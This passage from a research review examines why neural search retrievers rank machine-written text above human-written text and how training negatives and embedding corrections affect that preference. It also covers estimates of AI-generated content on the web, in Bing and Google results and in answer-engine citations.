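If rewriting lowers average perplexity by 4 and raises the average relevance score by 0.8 (invented numbers), β₂ is −0.2, so each extra point of perplexity lowers a passage's relevance score by 0.2. Wang and colleagues estimated β₂ for six retrievers on three datasets. It was negative in 16 of the 18 cases and statistically significant in 10.

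The method assumes that rewriting affects the score only through perplexity, which seems doubtful. Rewriting can also shorten a passage, tidy its structure or replace vague words with specific ones. If a retriever scores passages higher for any of these changes, the method still attributes the gain to perplexity. With only two sources, β₂ is in effect the average gap in score divided by the average gap in perplexity. It will therefore be negative whenever a retriever favours the rewrites and the rewrites are more predictable, whatever the real reason for the preference.

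Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why perplexity should matter. BERT learns language by predicting words that its trainers have hidden from it. Relevance training then adjusts the same network so that queries and relevant passages get similar embeddings. Let L₁ be the network's error in predicting the words of a passage and L₂ the negative of the passage's relevance score. Under certain conditions,

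∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d

where d is the passage's embedding, K contains only positive numbers and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In plain terms, a small change to the embedding that makes the words easier to predict also raises the relevance score. The proof assumes, among other things, that a query's embedding points in the same direction as its relevant passage's, and that relevance training leaves the link between embeddings and word prediction intact. It also simplifies the network's last step, and the researchers say that it doesn't cover every design in use.

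If the theory is right, a retriever that models language better should rank better and also be more biased toward machine-written text. Huang and colleagues' results fit this prediction in one respect. Of the five general-purpose embedding models they tested, the two that favoured human text most strongly, BCE and M3E, were also the weakest at finding relevant passages.

Wang and colleagues' correction follows directly from their second equation:

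corrected score = original score − β₂ × perplexity

Because β₂ is negative, the correction adds points to less predictable passages. The researchers estimated β₂ from only 128 examples. A search engine could store each passage's perplexity in advance. On DL19, a set of web-search questions, the correction narrowed TAS-B's relative difference from −49.2 to −10.0, and NDCG for the top three results rose from 75.0 to 75.6. In most other cases NDCG fell by less than 2 points. The largest drop, from 53.7 to 45.9, was for a plain BERT retriever on COVID-19 research.

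The correction often overshot. On a collection of scientific papers, ANCE went from almost neutral, at −1.6, to +26.3. Wang and colleagues had estimated the size of the perplexity effect on web-search questions, and that estimate apparently didn't carry over to scientific writing.

### Retrievers before and after relevance training

All the retrievers in these early studies had received relevance training, mostly on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of web-search questions with passages that people marked as relevant. This made it impossible to tell what that training had contributed. Xion and Nejdl separated relevance training from the stage before it by testing retrievers that work reasonably well without relevance training. One of these, Contriever, first learns from unlabelled text by treating two extracts from the same document as a match.

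The table gives the relative difference for the top result before and after training on MS MARCO. The two versions of AugTriever learned from queries generated by a program.

| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever (TQGen+) | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
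| AugTriever (All) | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Contriever shows the clearest change after training. The untrained version ranked the human-written passage first for 83 of SciFact's 300 queries and the machine-written one first for 68. After training, the counts were 72 and 93. These counts are small, but the same reversal occurred across 7,830 NQ320K queries.

The other rows support the paper's conclusion less well. Xion and Nejdl write that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings toward machine-written text, and seven of the eight results after training do favour it. But in three of the eight comparisons, training weakened or removed an extreme preference for machine-written text. Training also seems to have damaged the AugTriever models. On SciFact, the TQGen+ version ranked a relevant passage first for only about 29 of 300 queries, so its figure of −75.9 compares 9 queries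 with 20. The paper gives good evidence that pre-training alone doesn't produce a consistent preference, but weaker evidence that MS MARCO training always does.

When Xion and Nejdl trained the four retrievers on human-written NQ320K passages, all four came to favour human text, Contriever by +96.4. Training on rewritten versions of the same passages reversed Contriever's figure to −49.7. Training on human-written SciFact passages gave mixed results. The NQ320K training and test queries draw on the same collection, so the retrievers may partly have learned to recognise particular passages. Even so, the reversal suggests that the bias could grow as machine-written pages become common on the web, because the web data used to train retrievers may include more of them marked as relevant.

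Huang and colleagues ran a larger test of the role of training, using 13 retrievers and 14 of Cocktail's datasets. Five of the retrievers had relevance training, five were the general-purpose embedding models, and three had learned only from unlabelled text. The five with relevance training favoured machine-written passages in 69 of 70 comparisons, while the other two groups showed no common pattern. After Huang and colleagues trained the three unlabelled-text retrievers on MS MARCO, those three favoured machine-written passages in 38 of 42 comparisons. One of them, SimCSE, went from +0.384 to −0.053 on MS MARCO's own passages.

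The general-purpose models looked balanced as a group, but only because individual models leaned in opposite directions. BCE favoured human text on 12 of the 14 datasets, while GTE favoured machine-written text on 13, so engineers can't assume that a popular general-purpose model is neutral. These models also learn from a mixture of tasks, which for E5 includes MS MARCO, so they can't cleanly represent models without relevance training.

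### How style becomes a sign of relevance

People who mark passages as relevant are not asked to reward good prose, but relevant passages tend to be better written than the rest of a web collection. They often come from news articles, encyclopedias and product pages. The rest includes forum posts, menus and fragments of tables. Huang and colleagues compared the MS MARCO passages that people had marked as relevant to some query with all the others, and then compared rewritten passages with human ones. The differences ran in the same direction:

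| Comparison | Difference in perplexity | Difference in word rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages minus the rest | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| Machine-written minus human-written | −0.27 | +0.15 |

Measured in standard deviations, all four differences are small, and the difference in word rarity between relevant and other passages is tiny. But they are systematic, so a retriever could learn them from hundreds of thousands of training examples.

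The usual training method, contrastive learning, can turn such differences into part of the relevance score. In each step the retriever gets a query, one relevant passage and several negatives, which are passages that count as non-relevant. Training raises the relevant passage's score compared with those of the negatives. Mathematically, it minimizes

loss = −log [ exp(score of relevant passage) / sum of exp(score) over all the passages ]

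For an ideal retriever with unlimited data, the best possible score for passage d and query q is

score = log [ p⁺(d | q) / p⁻(d | q) ] + a constant for the query

Here p⁺ is the probability of meeting the passage among those relevant to the query, and p⁻ the probability of meeting it among the negatives. Huang and colleagues split each passage into its meaning and its style. The score then splits as well:

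score = log [ p⁺(meaning) / p⁻(meaning) ] + log [ p⁺(style | meaning) / p⁻(style | meaning) ] + constant

If relevant passages and negatives with the same meaning have the same mix of styles, the second term is zero. But if 60 per cent of the relevant passages with a given meaning are fluent and only 40 per cent of the negatives are (invented numbers), a fluent passage gains log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and a clumsy one loses the same amount. The pattern is real in the training data, so ignoring style would raise the retriever's training loss. Machine-written text that appears later gets the bonus for fluency whether or not it is more relevant.

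The argument describes an ideal retriever, which real ones only approximate. It shows how a bias can arise but not how large it will be. It also explains why other training methods need not have the same effect. When a model learns that two sentences mean the same thing, either sentence can serve as the query, so the text matched to the query has no particular style.

Huang and colleagues looked for signs of this process in the embeddings. They subtracted the embedding of each human-written passage from that of its rewrite and averaged the results to find the direction in which rewriting moves a passage. They then found the direction from non-relevant MS MARCO passages to relevant ones, choosing non-relevant passages that BM25 had ranked highly so that the topics would be similar. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. These embeddings have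 768 dimensions, in which 99.7 per cent of random pairs have a cosine between −0.11 and 0.11. For most of the collections, the cosine between the two measured directions was above 0.11.

Outperforming random vectors is weak evidence, because real embeddings tend to cluster in certain directions. The researchers therefore also ran 1,000 trials in which they reversed the human-to-machine difference for a random selection of pairs. None of these trials matched the real alignment. Individual passages varied considerably, however. In a collection of Wikipedia passages for fact-checking, the average cosine between one passage's shift and the shared direction was only 0.15, and rewriting moved at least one passage the opposite way.

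These results give perplexity a much smaller role than Wang and colleagues did. Across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, Huang and colleagues found correlations between perplexity and relevance score of only −0.033 to −0.021 for the five retrievers with relevance training, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1 per cent of the variation in scores. Most of the pairs match a query with a passage on some other topic, where meaning has the most influence on the score. Perplexity could still affect which of two versions of one passage ranks higher, but the correlations are too weak to show that it is the main cause.

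Xion and Nejdl tested whether low perplexity explains the preference for machine-written passages, using the retrievers themselves to measure it. They attached BERT's word-predicting part to each trained retriever to measure how predictable a passage was to that retriever, and counted how often the more predictable version of a passage also got the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the preference, this should happen much more than half the time. The rate stayed near or below 50 per cent, and for Contriever on SciFact it was 42.2 per cent before MS MARCO training and 46.1 per cent after. A weakness of the method is that the word-predicting part was never trained to work with the altered network. When Wang and colleagues used the same kind of hybrid, retrievers that predicted words better also ranked better, except for Contriever, one of the two models Xion and Nejdl tested.

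A simpler possible explanation is length, since most of Cocktail's rewrites are 5 to 20 per cent shorter than the originals and some dense retrievers favour short passages. Huang and colleagues used a different language model, from the Qwen family, to write versions that were 3 to 45 per cent longer than the originals. The five retrievers with relevance training still favoured the machine-written version in 64 of 70 comparisons, but the preference was usually weaker and only 34 of those differences were statistically significant. Length therefore seems to explain part of the original gap, but how much is unclear because the model changed as well as the length.

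The two 2026 papers appear to conflict on the effect of training on Google's Natural Questions. Huang and colleagues tested DPR, a retriever trained only on that dataset, and found that it favoured machine-written passages on all 14 datasets, with an average ΔNDSR of −0.263. Xion and Nejdl's training on NQ320K, which is drawn from Natural Questions, had the opposite effect. The choice of negatives, the non-relevant passages used in training, may explain the difference. DPR's negatives included passages picked by a search system, but Xion and Nejdl don't describe how they chose theirs.

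### Two remedies and their cost

The best evidence that training data causes the bias comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained BERT on MS MARCO several times, changing only the negatives. Standard practice combines two kinds. In-batch negatives are passages that people marked as relevant to other queries in the same training batch. Hard negatives are passages that a search system ranked highly for the query but nobody marked as relevant. In-batch negatives have the same style as the relevant passages, since each is relevant to another query. Hard negatives come from the whole web collection and are less polished.

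| Negatives used in training | Average ΔNDSR | Average NDCG (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| In-batch only | −0.024 | 0.475 |
| Both kinds (standard) | −0.099 | 0.493 |
| Hard only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| Hard, but chosen from passages relevant to other queries | −0.023 | 0.478 |

Using only in-batch negatives removed about three-quarters of the average bias. The bias stayed just as low when difficult negatives were picked from other queries' relevant passages (last row), so the difficulty of hard negatives wasn't the problem. Repeating the first three setups with different random seeds gave the same order. Some bias remained, with the in-batch retriever still scoring −0.182 on research about COVID-19. Either other causes are at work there, or the rewritten passages actually suited the queries better.

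The change also lowered average NDCG from 0.493 to 0.475, a loss of nearly 4 per cent of the standard retriever's score. NDCG didn't change on the main MS MARCO test, but it fell from 0.706 to 0.640 on DL19 and from 0.418 to 0.350 on a collection of arguments. The operator of a commercial search engine would probably consider losses of this size serious. Drawing hard negatives from other queries' relevant passages recovered only a little of the lost quality.

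The second remedy leaves the retriever as it is and edits the passage embeddings. If n is the direction from human-written to machine-written text, scaled to length 1, then each passage embedding v becomes

v′ = v − (v · n) n

This removes the part of the embedding that lies along n. In one set of tests, the researchers estimated n from 1,000 pairs per dataset. Average NDCG fell by no more than 0.003 for any of five retrievers, and the largest drop on a single dataset was ANCE's on MS MARCO, from 0.590 to 0.568. However, between 28 and 90 per cent of the bias remained. In a stricter test on all 14 datasets, they estimated n without using the dataset they were correcting, and 13 to 68 per cent of the bias remained.

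Huang and colleagues also applied Wang and colleagues' perplexity correction to the same retriever scores. Across 25 combinations of retriever and dataset, the correction left 64.5 per cent of the bias, compared with 51.2 per cent for the edited embeddings. This fits the view that perplexity is one part of a broader difference in style. Removing a single direction from the embeddings doesn't capture all of that difference either.

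Dai and colleagues had earlier proposed an adjustable penalty during training for retrievers that score a rewrite above its original. All these methods raise the question of whether a search engine should correct the preference at all. Wang and colleagues point out that a rewrite may be more coherent and pleasant to read, which would be a reason to rank it higher. They also argue that human authors need some reward for writing the originals. Removing a style bonus that relevance training created by accident is easier to justify than ranking human-written text above equally useful machine-written text, which is what the perplexity correction did when it overshot.

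### Word matching and reranking

BM25 uses no embeddings or pre-training, so neither explanation applies to it. It ranks a rewrite higher if the rewrite repeats the query's words or cuts filler around them, and lower if it replaces them with synonyms. When Dai and colleagues searched each SciFact collection separately, BM25's top result was relevant for 46.0 per cent of queries with the originals and 46.3 per cent with the rewrites. On NQ320K, where rewriting had changed more of the words, the figure fell from 12.9 to 11.9 per cent. According to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, word-matching methods favour human-written text in some collections and machine-written text in others. A search engine that uses BM25 to choose candidates may therefore exclude a rewritten page before a neural model can favour it.

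Rerankers run after first-stage retrieval and have more influence on the first few results. A neural reranker processes the query and passage together instead of comparing separate embeddings. Dai and colleagues found that source bias was more severe in neural rerankers than in first-stage retrievers. Rerankers usually learn from the same kind of relevance labels as retrievers, so the training explanation could extend to them, but Huang and colleagues tested only dense retrievers.

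Some newer systems rerank passages by giving a general language model the query, the passages and a written instruction. These rerankers resemble the language-model judges that strongly preferred machine-written résumé summaries. That preference may not carry over, because the résumé judges had to pick the stronger text, while a reranker has to pick the text that answers the query. If these rerankers do favour machine-written passages, relevance training isn't the obvious cause, since a general model can rerank without it.

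### From rewritten pairs to live search

The paired experiments isolate the effect of wording by comparing human-written passages with machine rewrites that take their facts from them. They show which version ranks higher when the two are about equally useful. Pages on the live web almost always differ in more than wording. A page that a language model writes from a short prompt may contain errors or leave out detail that the searcher needs, and it has no human-written counterpart with the same content. The experiments therefore can't show whether machine-written pages displace better human ones.

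The mix of text is also artificial, because half of each test collection is machine-written and every relevant human passage has exactly one close competitor. On the web, a query may have no machine-written competitors, in which case a preference for machine-written wording changes nothing, or it may have hundreds, in which case even a slight preference could fill the first page with machine-written results. ΔNDSR depends on this mix, so a value from Cocktail can't be converted into an expected share of live results.

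The size of the bias depends on which model rewrote the text. On SciFact, five of the six retrievers that Wang and colleagues tested showed less bias toward GPT-4's rewrites than toward Llama 2's, and one of the five slightly favoured the human originals over GPT-4's. But newer models don't necessarily produce less bias. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the retrievers with relevance training favoured rewrites by Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, in all 25 comparisons, by margins nearly as large as for Llama 2's. The tests haven't covered the strongest models of late 2026.

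The retrievers are also much simpler than a commercial search engine. They are research models that score short passages, typically 50 to 200 words, by text alone. In Google's ranking, links and clicks could outweigh a small advantage in wording. Google's RankEmbed retriever has had relevance training, the step that produces source bias in the research models, but whether it has the bias depends on details Google hasn't published, such as its choice of negatives. Audits of live results can measure how much machine-written text reaches searchers, but they can't easily separate a preference for its wording from the other reasons a page ranks well.

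## How much machine-written text reaches search results

How much source bias affects searchers depends partly on how many machine-written pages compete with human-written ones on the live web. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the more careful counts. It labels whole sites, and counts a site as machine-written only if language models wrote most of its informational prose with little human input.

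### How DeGenTWeb labels a site

Detectors of machine-written text make too many mistakes on single pages for this job. If 5 per cent of sites were machine-written, a false positive rate of 1 per cent would make about a sixth of the flags wrong, even if the detector missed nothing. But the same person or model usually writes many pages on a site, so a detector that is right more often than wrong gets more reliable as it reads more of them. DeGenTWeb uses this in five steps:

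1. It fetches pages from the site and extracts the main text, leaving out menus and adverts.
2. It discards pages that have no English text, have fewer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), consist mostly of lists or repeated fragments, or share more than half their text with other pages on the site.
3. It scores 15 of the remaining pages with Binoculars, an open-source detector that uses a pair of language models to judge how predictable a text is. Lower scores suggest machine writing. A site with fewer than 15 usable pages gets no label.
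4. It takes the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th percentile of the 15 scores, which gives nine numbers, s₁ to s₉.
5. It computes w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉ + b and labels the site according to whether the result is above or below zero.

The nine weights and the constant b come from training on sites of known origin. The human-written examples are 10,000 sites from a 2014 web archive. To produce the machine-written ones, He and colleagues had eight language models describe the pages of 1,172 of those sites and then write new pages from the descriptions alone.

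In tests on sites held back from training, DeGenTWeb wrongly flagged 0.12 per cent of the human-written sites and missed 1.5 per cent of the machine-written ones. It missed 15.2 per cent when it had only one page per site instead of 15. It wrongly flagged at most 3 of 328 sites whose human-written pages a language model had reworded to polish them. One of its few false positives was a site that hosts the Bible, which is very predictable to language models because it appears so often in their training data.

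### Bing's answers to how-to questions

Between February and August 2025, He and colleagues searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 random wikiHow articles and collected the top 20 results for each. At least one of the top ten results was on a mostly machine-written site for 43.8 per cent of the queries, and at least one of the top 20 was for 63.5 per cent. DeGenTWeb could label 18,169 of the sites and classified 2,470 of them (13.6 per cent) as mostly machine-written. At its measured error rate, about 20 of those 2,470 would be false positives.

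The results pointed to 59,046 sites, and more than two-thirds of them had no label. An unlabelled site can't add to the 43.8 per cent, so the true figure may be a good deal higher. The 13.6 per cent could be too high or too low for the unlabelled sites, since many of them have less prose. The label describes a whole site, so a particular result could be one of its human-written pages.

Among sites that reached Bing's top 20, the machine-written ones ranked slightly lower than the others, with a median rank of 12 compared with 11 and an average of 11.7 compared with 11.2. The comparison can't show whether Bing had pushed other machine-written sites further down or left them out of its index. It also doesn't adjust for links, age or usefulness. Bing's ranking models could favour machine-written wording, as many research retrievers do, while the sites' weaker reputations cancel out the advantage.

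The DeGenTWeb team also labelled 117,069 sites from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. From January 2020 to July 2026, 7.3 per cent were mostly machine-written. When the team dated each site by its earliest sampled page, the share rose from 2.0 per cent in the second half of 2022 to 25.0 per cent in the first half of 2025, and was 20.9 per cent in January to July 2026. The team describes the last figure as the share of all sites archived in those months, but it appears to cover only the 2,839 sites that first turned up then, so it is better evidence about new sites than about the web as a whole.

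All these shares are probably too low. Binoculars misses much of the text that the newest language models write, which may also explain the dip after early 2025. A site that switched to machine writing may also still have too many human-written pages to count as machine-written. Among 34,172 sites with enough dated pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14 per cent had clearly lower Binoculars scores afterwards. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only about 1 per cent showed such a drop.

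### Old addresses, new owners and advertising

About two-thirds of the machine-written sites in Bing's results had an archived page from before 2023. Some had changed purpose. CGS.org belonged to a non-profit, the Center for Governmental Studies, in 1997 and later hosted generic posts on topics from weather to tattoos. HackySackGame.com was an empty placeholder in 2013 and later hosted advice about injuries. Other sites kept their subject but changed how they produced text. For 883 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, Binoculars flagged 5.4 per cent of the earlier pages and 65.3 per cent of the later ones. Sites that switched also seem to have published faster.

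These histories could make reputation a less reliable defence. An old web address may keep the links it earned under an earlier owner or with earlier writers, so a search engine that relies on those links could trust the new text too much. The researchers didn't measure whether this happened.

The usual motive for publishing machine-written text seems to be money. In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6 per cent of machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive, such as adverts, affiliate links or a service for sale, compared with 59.9 per cent of other sites. Many belonged to businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, that used a language model to fill out their websites. Personal sites were rarely machine-written. Bing's results did not show this financial gap, perhaps because sites that rank for how-to questions tend to be commercial anyway.

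Operators of the machine-written sites also seemed less interested in getting readers to return. Only 3.1 per cent of their sites had links for subscriptions or donations, against 8.6 per cent of the other sites. They also used newsletter tools less and more often ran advertising that almost any site can sign up for. This fits a business that earns a little from each visitor who arrives through a search and doesn't return.

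Some owners run many machine-written sites. Google's advertising service gives each payee an ID, and 17.3 per cent of the machine-written sites with an advertising ID or affiliate tag shared it with another site in the sample, about twice the rate for other sites. The largest group had 18 sites and over 290,000 posts under one ID. Each site covered a single narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another group of 32 near-identical sites had no adverts and was apparently built to sell links, because the sites linked to others in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to raise their search rankings.

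### What the other estimates count

Published estimates of machine-written text on the web vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, used a detector built by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software. The 74 per cent includes every new page with any AI-generated text. According to a breakdown that Gandon (2026) relayed on a web-standards mailing list, 71.7 per cent of the pages mixed human and AI-generated text, and only 2.5 per cent were purely AI-generated.

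*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, estimates that about 50 per cent of new English-language articles are AI-generated, and that the share has been flat since early 2025. It counts an article as AI-generated if AI wrote more than half of it. The estimate averages the results of three commercial detectors, each of which flagged fewer than 2 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated. It covers only articles and lists, which are among the easiest pages to mass-produce.

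Two research groups estimated how many of all web pages, old and new, contain AI-written or AI-edited text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 archive for the Pew Research Center. They found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10 per cent of all pages and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 2019 to 2026. They estimated that about 24 per cent of all pages and 32.8 per cent of English-language pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

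The estimates of 10 and 32.8 per cent differ widely even though both groups used the same archive and largely the same detector. Visokay and colleagues leave out pages with under 500 characters of text and correct for the detectors' errors, including missed machine-written text. They may also count lighter machine editing. Nobody has worked out how much each difference contributes, so the share remains uncertain by a factor of about three. Both groups find that it is rising quickly. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

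The machine-written share of new articles can stay flat while the machine-written share of the whole web grows, because new pages add to the old ones. But this doesn't explain why the growth sped up. Pages other than articles may be the reason, or the web may be adding and replacing pages faster.

Visokay and colleagues found that machine-written text is less common on well-linked sites. They sorted domains by PageRank, a link-based measure that Google also uses. In the most-linked tier, which includes WordPress.org, Harvard and the Financial Times, 11.6 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. In the least-linked tier, which includes most small-business and personal sites, 27.5 per cent did. Adjusting for language, length and type of domain hardly changed the difference. A search engine that favours well-linked sites should therefore show less machine-written text than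 a random sample of the web would, even without detecting it.

The available figures for Google are consistent with this. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. It classes 14 per cent of the articles there as AI-generated, far below the agency's figure for new articles. Ahrefs' *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* reports that pages with less than half AI-generated text held 82.2 per cent of the top three positions in June 2026, leaving nearly 18 per cent for the rest. EMARKETER's *Google’s rankings prioritize quality, suggesting AI origins aren’t highly important* adds that 5.3 per cent of the top-ranking pages were entirely AI-generated.

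| Source | What it counted | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | New pages, April 2025 | Any AI-generated text | 74.2% |
| Gandon (same data) | New pages, April 2025 | Only AI-generated text | 2.5% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | More than half AI-generated | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All archived pages, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited text | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Archived English pages, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
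| He and colleagues | Sites in Bing results, 2025 | Mostly machine-written site | 13.6% |
| Graphite | Articles in Google results, June 2025 | More than half AI-generated | 14% |
| Ahrefs | Pages in Google's top three, June 2026 | At least half AI-generated | 17.8% |

The two companies draw opposite conclusions about ranking. Graphite emphasises that machine-written articles do badly, holding only 7 per cent of first places and ranking below human-written articles for the same search term. Ahrefs emphasises that Google doesn't penalise them. *AI-Generated Content Does Not Hurt Your Google Rankings (600,000 Pages Analyzed)* (Ong, 2025) describes the company's 2025 study. Search Engine Journal reports that the study found a correlation of 0.011, practically zero, between the share of a page that was AI-generated and the page's position.

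Both could be right, since a cheaply produced article on a little-known site may rank low because of the site and not its wording. But both companies have something to sell. Ahrefs was about to release its detector to customers when it published the 74 per cent figure, and a finding that cheaply produced articles don't rank suits an agency that sells advice on growth. Their detectors and samples also differ, so the small differences between their figures for Google don't mean much.

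### An experiment with a growing machine-written pool

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), researchers at the South Korean search company NAVER simulated what would happen if the machine-written share kept growing, which live results can't show. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They then had a small language model, GPT-5-nano, write 20 more pages per question by blending random selections of the ten originals. They instructed it to act as a search-optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords from those originals.

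The researchers added the new pages to each pool one at a time, raising the machine-written share from zero to 67 per cent (20 of 30 pages). At each stage, BM25 or a language model ranked the pool, and another language model wrote an answer from the top ten pages.

| Machine-written share of pool | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, language-model ranker | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, language-model ranker |
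|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

At the last stage, a ranker with no preference between human and machine text would have filled 67 per cent of the top ten with machine-written pages. Both rankers went well above that share, yet the answers stayed about as accurate as before, a state Yu and colleagues call "deceptively healthy".

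The accuracy is easier to explain given that a stronger language model judged 66.8 per cent of the blended pages correct, compared with 51.7 per cent of the originals. Each blended page could draw on several originals, which is a good reason for it to rank higher. The instruction to include keywords must also have helped, particularly with BM25, which only matches words. The experiment shows that optimised summaries can crowd out the pages they summarise, but these advantages mean it isn't a clean test of source bias.

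In a second, adversarial condition, the language model wrote the added pages as clickbait without seeing the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones. The judge still rated 38.4 per cent of these pages correct. They took up 14 per cent of BM25's top ten when they made up a third of the pool, 24 per cent at half and 19 per cent at two-thirds. Their share of the language-model ranker's top ten never exceeded 0.1 per cent.

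Answer accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68.2 to 65.6 per cent, because the model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited the misleading pages. With the language-model ranker, accuracy ended at 67.9 per cent, close to where it began. Yu and colleagues credit that ranker with detecting and suppressing bad pages, but it may have scored them lower because they were less relevant. The misleading pages were generated separately, without using the original pages, and Yu and colleagues did not test the ranker on false pages that matched the question as well as the blended ones did. A spammer could combine the two methods by rewriting a good page and changing one important fact. Language-model rankers are also expensive to run at scale, so BM25's weakness still matters.

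### What answer engines cite

Answer engines retrieve web pages and use a language model to write an answer that cites them. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four answer engines through their public web interfaces. The health and politics questions came from a collection of real queries to such engines, and the environmental questions came from users of a climate chatbot. The four engines cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers could extract text from 73 per cent of these and ran it through Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text.

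In the audit, about 16 per cent of the sources that could be read were AI-generated. The share was 27.8 per cent for Copilot, 14.7 for Gemini, 9.4 for Perplexity and 7.3 for ChatGPT. Microsoft makes both Copilot and Bing, so the two might share a weakness, but the audit isn't enough to confirm that. Health questions had the highest share of AI-generated sources, at 16.3 per cent of all sources cited, although the paper's introduction lists the environment as highest.

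These figures may also be underestimates. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, it missed 31 per cent, assuming all 105 were machine-written. They also checked 200 of the flagged sources and found no statement that AI had helped write them.

The flagged sources were spread across many domains. The 25 most-cited domains, led by Wikipedia and several government sites, supplied only 2.9 per cent of them, and two-thirds of the domains with any flagged source had just one. Blocking a list of known domains would therefore remove few of these sources. To reduce them, an answer engine would have to assess pages on thousands of sites that it rarely cites. One of the larger suppliers, with 28 flagged pages, was factually.co, which calls itself an AI-powered research tool, so in that case one AI system was citing the output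 of another.

In June 2025, the agency Graphite classed 18 per cent of the articles cited by both ChatGPT and Perplexity as AI-generated, about twice the share Allaham and Diakopoulos found for those two services in their audit. Graphite looked only at articles and lists, whereas the audit included official and scientific pages, which are less often machine-written.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) audited the summaries that Google places above its search results, using 55,393 trending queries from March and April 2026. They assessed the credibility of sources, not whether they were machine-written. The sites cited in the summaries were more credible on average than those on the first page of ordinary results. But 11 per cent of the 98,020 claims they checked had no support in the text of the cited pages, and such claims were not much less common when the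 cited sites were more credible. The summaries could therefore contain unsupported claims even if they cited only human-written pages.

### Harm without lower accuracy

If answers stay as accurate as before, machine-written text in search results isn't obviously harmful. Any harm would have to be something that accuracy scores don't measure. Someone descaling a kettle needs to know that vinegar dissolves limescale, and may not care whether a person wrote the sentence. In the NAVER experiment, the blended pages were right more often than the pages they displaced.

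Machine-written text can also make search results less independent of one another. A reader who finds that three results agree will usually take this as confirmation. If all three are derived from the same original, their agreement adds no evidence, and they may all repeat its mistakes. Yu and colleagues describe a "collapse in source diversity", but they measured the share of machine-written pages. A better measure would trace the claims in the top ten results to their origins and count the separate origins. Some early evidence that answers become more alike comes from simulations by Graphite, described in Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026). In these simulations, models that relied on AI-generated reference material became increasingly likely to give the same recommendations.

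Blended pages also harm the people who write the originals, though more slowly. Every blended page in the experiment drew on existing pages, which stayed in the pool however low they ranked. On the web, a site that loses its visitors may stop publishing, which would leave less new material to blend. Answer engines also reduce visits to sites. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite a randomised field experiment in which Google's summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent. Measuring accuracy at a single point in time can't detect this damage, which would appear first on subjects where the facts change and someone has to find out the new ones.

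Accuracy on factual questions is also a poor measure of pages whose value depends on who wrote them. A kettle review is useful because the reviewer has used the kettle. The invented authors on the 18 sites with a shared advertising ID claim experience that nobody had, which misleads readers even if everything else on the page is true. An average can also hide problems, since accuracy could rise on trivia and fall on drug interactions without changing the overall figure. Allaham and Diakopoulos found many machine-written sources behind health answers but didn't check whether those sources were wrong. Doing so would be the most direct test of harm to searchers, and would require experts to check each claim.

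## Recommendation systems and feedback from readers

A news feed keeps learning from how readers respond to the articles it shows them. Machine-written text can therefore affect both how the feed ranks articles and what it later learns from readers' clicks.

### Matching articles to a click history

A typical news recommender compares the embedding c of each candidate article with a vector u that combines the articles the reader has opened. It usually multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the results:

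score = u₁c₁ + u₂c₂ + … + uₙcₙ

Suppose embeddings had only two entries, one for celebrity news and one for sport (all numbers are invented). A reader who mostly opens celebrity stories might have the vector (0.8, 0.2). A royal wedding story with the vector (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74, and a match report with (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.34. If a language model's rewrite of the wedding story has the vector (0.95, 0.1), it scores 0.78 and ranks above the original, although both describe the same event.

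Machine-written articles can enter this process as candidates, as in the example. When a reader opens one, it also becomes part of that reader's click history and moves the reader's vector, perhaps towards more text of the same kind. When engineers retrain the model on recent clicks, the machine-written articles change the model, and with it the vectors of every article and reader.

### Real and fake news in four phases

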